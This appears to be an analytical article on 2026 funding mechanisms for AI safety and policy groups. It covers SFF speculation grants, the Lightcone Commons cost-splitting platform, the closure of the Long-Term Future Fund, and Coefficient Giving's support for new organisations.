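SFF uses speculation grants to speed up its funding decisions. About 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants outside the main round. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

A speculation grant is mostly an advance. If the main round later recommends a larger sum, SFF subtracts the advance from the award. A group that wins $500,000 in the main round after a $50,000 advance still gets $500,000 in total, but some of it arrives months earlier. If the main round recommends less than the advance, the group keeps the full advance. In 2025, the Secure AI Project received $520,000 from speculators, $137,000 more than the $383,000 the main round recommended.

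The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) uses "impact futures" to adjust each speculator's budget. In principle this rewards speculators for spotting good groups early, though it may also encourage them to pick groups that the next evaluators are likely to admire.

These grants can pay for any cost, and they arrive quickly enough to save a group that is about to miss payroll, but most are small. Among the 20 policy groups in the 2025 round, the median grant was $75,000, enough to employ one adviser for half a year, and The Future Society received only $10,000. The smaller grants can't sustain a group with ten employees, and many probably serve mainly to get groups into SFF's main round, since winning one guarantees a place. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a grant of this kind.

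### Splitting the bill between donors

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which applies a similar method to any number of donors. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, and previously helped develop SFF's software.

Lightcone Commons tries to deal with donors' incentive to let others give first. Investors want to get into a good company early, but donors have a reason to wait, because if somebody else pays for a group they both like, they can spend their own money on something else. According to its website, "everyone wants to be last" in non-profit funding. This affects salaries and rent most. A donor who cares about one particular study may have to pay for it herself, but any of a group's supporters could pay its accountant, so each can hope that another will.

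Donors and evaluators on the platform list what they would fund and the most they would give. When two donors want to support the same group, they divide the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, one donor might have $10 million for the round and be willing to give a think tank up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. The larger donor would pay $66,667 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one $33,333. The smaller donor would then pay the remaining $50,000.

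Under this rule, donors may still be tempted to wait for others to pay. If the larger donor pretends not to want to fund the think tank, the smaller one has to pay the whole $150,000. But evaluators and donors can see most of one another's reasoning before the round ends, which should make it harder for a donor to keep pretending without being noticed.

Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, and two of those five percentage points go to the evaluators. By November the donors had settled the first round's grants, and Lightcone Commons expected them to give about $45 million, up from its original estimate of $15–25 million. At the full rate, the evaluators would receive $900,000, or $60,000 each if the 15 confirmed by November shared it equally, but some donors pay lower fees. Good pay should attract better evaluators, but tying it to the size of the grants also gives them a reason to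 recommend large grants and to please the biggest donors.

Speed is the clearest gain for applicants. The first round closed on August 23 and aimed for decisions two months later, compared with five months at SFF. Lightcone Commons now wants to run a round every month, and Habryka hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks early in 2027. For the hypothetical group spending $125,000 a month, cutting the wait from two months to three weeks would reduce the reserves it needs by about $160,000. Applications also stay in the system for later rounds, so a director doesn't have to reapply after a refusal.

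The platform also suits lobbying groups better than most others do. It can arrange grants to 501(c)(4) organisations through a company that signs the contracts. *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's launch post, promises that no donor or evaluator can block a grant that somebody else wants to make. Habryka can still refuse to send a grant through the platform's own legal entities, but the donor can then pay the group directly. A group that SFC would not handle could therefore still get money here if a single donor wanted to fund it.

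None of this gives anyone a longer grant. Donors can join or leave at any time before a round ends. Once they commit, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bans those who don't from future rounds. The next round starts with whichever donors are there at the time, so a think tank might win money in March and find in September that its main supporter has left. Monthly rounds could also tempt donors to give smaller sums more often, since groups can return in later rounds. Two of the first round's main donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund SFF's main round, so a group that wins money from both sources has fewer independent supporters than it may appear to.

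### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the field's oldest sources of small grants, closed in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. It accepted applications at any time and didn't require an introduction.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained that its managers had other valuable work to do and that more funders now paid for similar projects. The fund also belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which made some of its most promising grants legally difficult. Grants for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy took up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk, and the lead gradually began to avoid grants that would be hard for the charity to process.

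A policy group can also lose funding without anyone judging its work to be poor, because a $40,000 grant may not justify several days of a lawyer's time, even if the law allows the grant. Larger funders can spread the cost of legal advice over more money, but they are often less interested in small grants.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, most of it through Lightcone Commons, and gave the other $900,000 to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The same charity houses the new fund and is trying to make awkward grants easier to process.

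The successor fund will be of limited use to established think tanks. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes it as a fund for new projects, with most grants below $150,000 and very few above $300,000. Existing organisations can apply for money for a new idea, but the fund leaves established groups mainly to larger donors. It also won't pay for work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless the work involves AI.

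Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which pooled gifts from the public. Both closures affect people who want to give a few hundred dollars and let an expert choose the recipient. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity can't rely on its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to decide whether to trust the successor, because the team and scope have changed. Small donors have been an important source of flexible money for groups such as Rethink Priorities. They can still give directly, but many used a fund because they didn't want to choose.

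### Whether money for new groups leaves old ones behind

Coefficient Giving has put more of its effort into starting organisations. Its *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, invites people to found new AI safety groups. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea, $2 million to $20 million to establish an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one.

Start-up money on this scale covers costs that project grants often miss, because a new group has to hire a director, open an office and set up its accounts before it has any projects to charge them to. The money can also arrive quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. Tsimerman has a Fields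 Medal, though, so most founders should probably expect a longer wait.

Funding new groups gets harder over time because the existing ones still need money. A funder with $30 million a year can support 20 policy groups that each cost $1.5 million a year. If it starts ten a year and keeps them all, it reaches its limit after two years. From the third year on, it has to add $15 million to its budget every year, drop ten groups a year or find other donors for them. Coefficient Giving's budget is growing fast enough to postpone this choice. If the growth stops, many recently hired people could need new funding at the same time.

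Funders run short of staff time before they run short of money, because recruiting founders takes much more time than renewing grants, as the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. A grantmaker who can handle 30 renewals a year at 40 hours each has time for only 15 if she spends 600 hours starting three new groups. The other 15 groups may wait longer for an answer, even if there is plenty of money to fund them.

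There isn't much evidence that Coefficient Giving is neglecting its existing grantees. It has given Redwood Research, an established safety group, more than $70 million over two years, and BlueDot Impact has three years of core support, but neither is a small policy group. On the public list for its main AI fund, the average grant rose from about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million among the 2026 grants listed by November. Late publication of smaller grants could explain some of this rise, but it would also fit with staff favouring large grants because they have too little time.

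New groups have several other possible sources of money. BlueDot Impact makes seed grants of up to $200,000, and Halcyon Futures, which helps people found safety organisations, offers non-profits up to $3 million. A five-year-old think tank that needs $1.5 million a year to continue its existing work has fewer options. Its director may be tempted to present ordinary work as a new project, or to start a second organisation, with the added expense of its own accountant, to qualify for start-up money.

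Funders have good reasons to favour founders. Some risks may have nobody working on them, and an old group can survive for years on habit and loyalty. If a new organisation would do twice as much good as the one it displaces, funders would be wrong to keep the old one for the sake of its staff. But they can only compare the two if someone has time to look at both.

Coefficient Giving tells applicants to Project Tailwind that a founder whose work is going well can apply for more money before the first grant runs out, perhaps within three months of receiving it. The same rule would help older groups. For a think tank on a one-year grant, a firm answer in month six would be far more useful than one in month twelve, when its best adviser may already have accepted another job.
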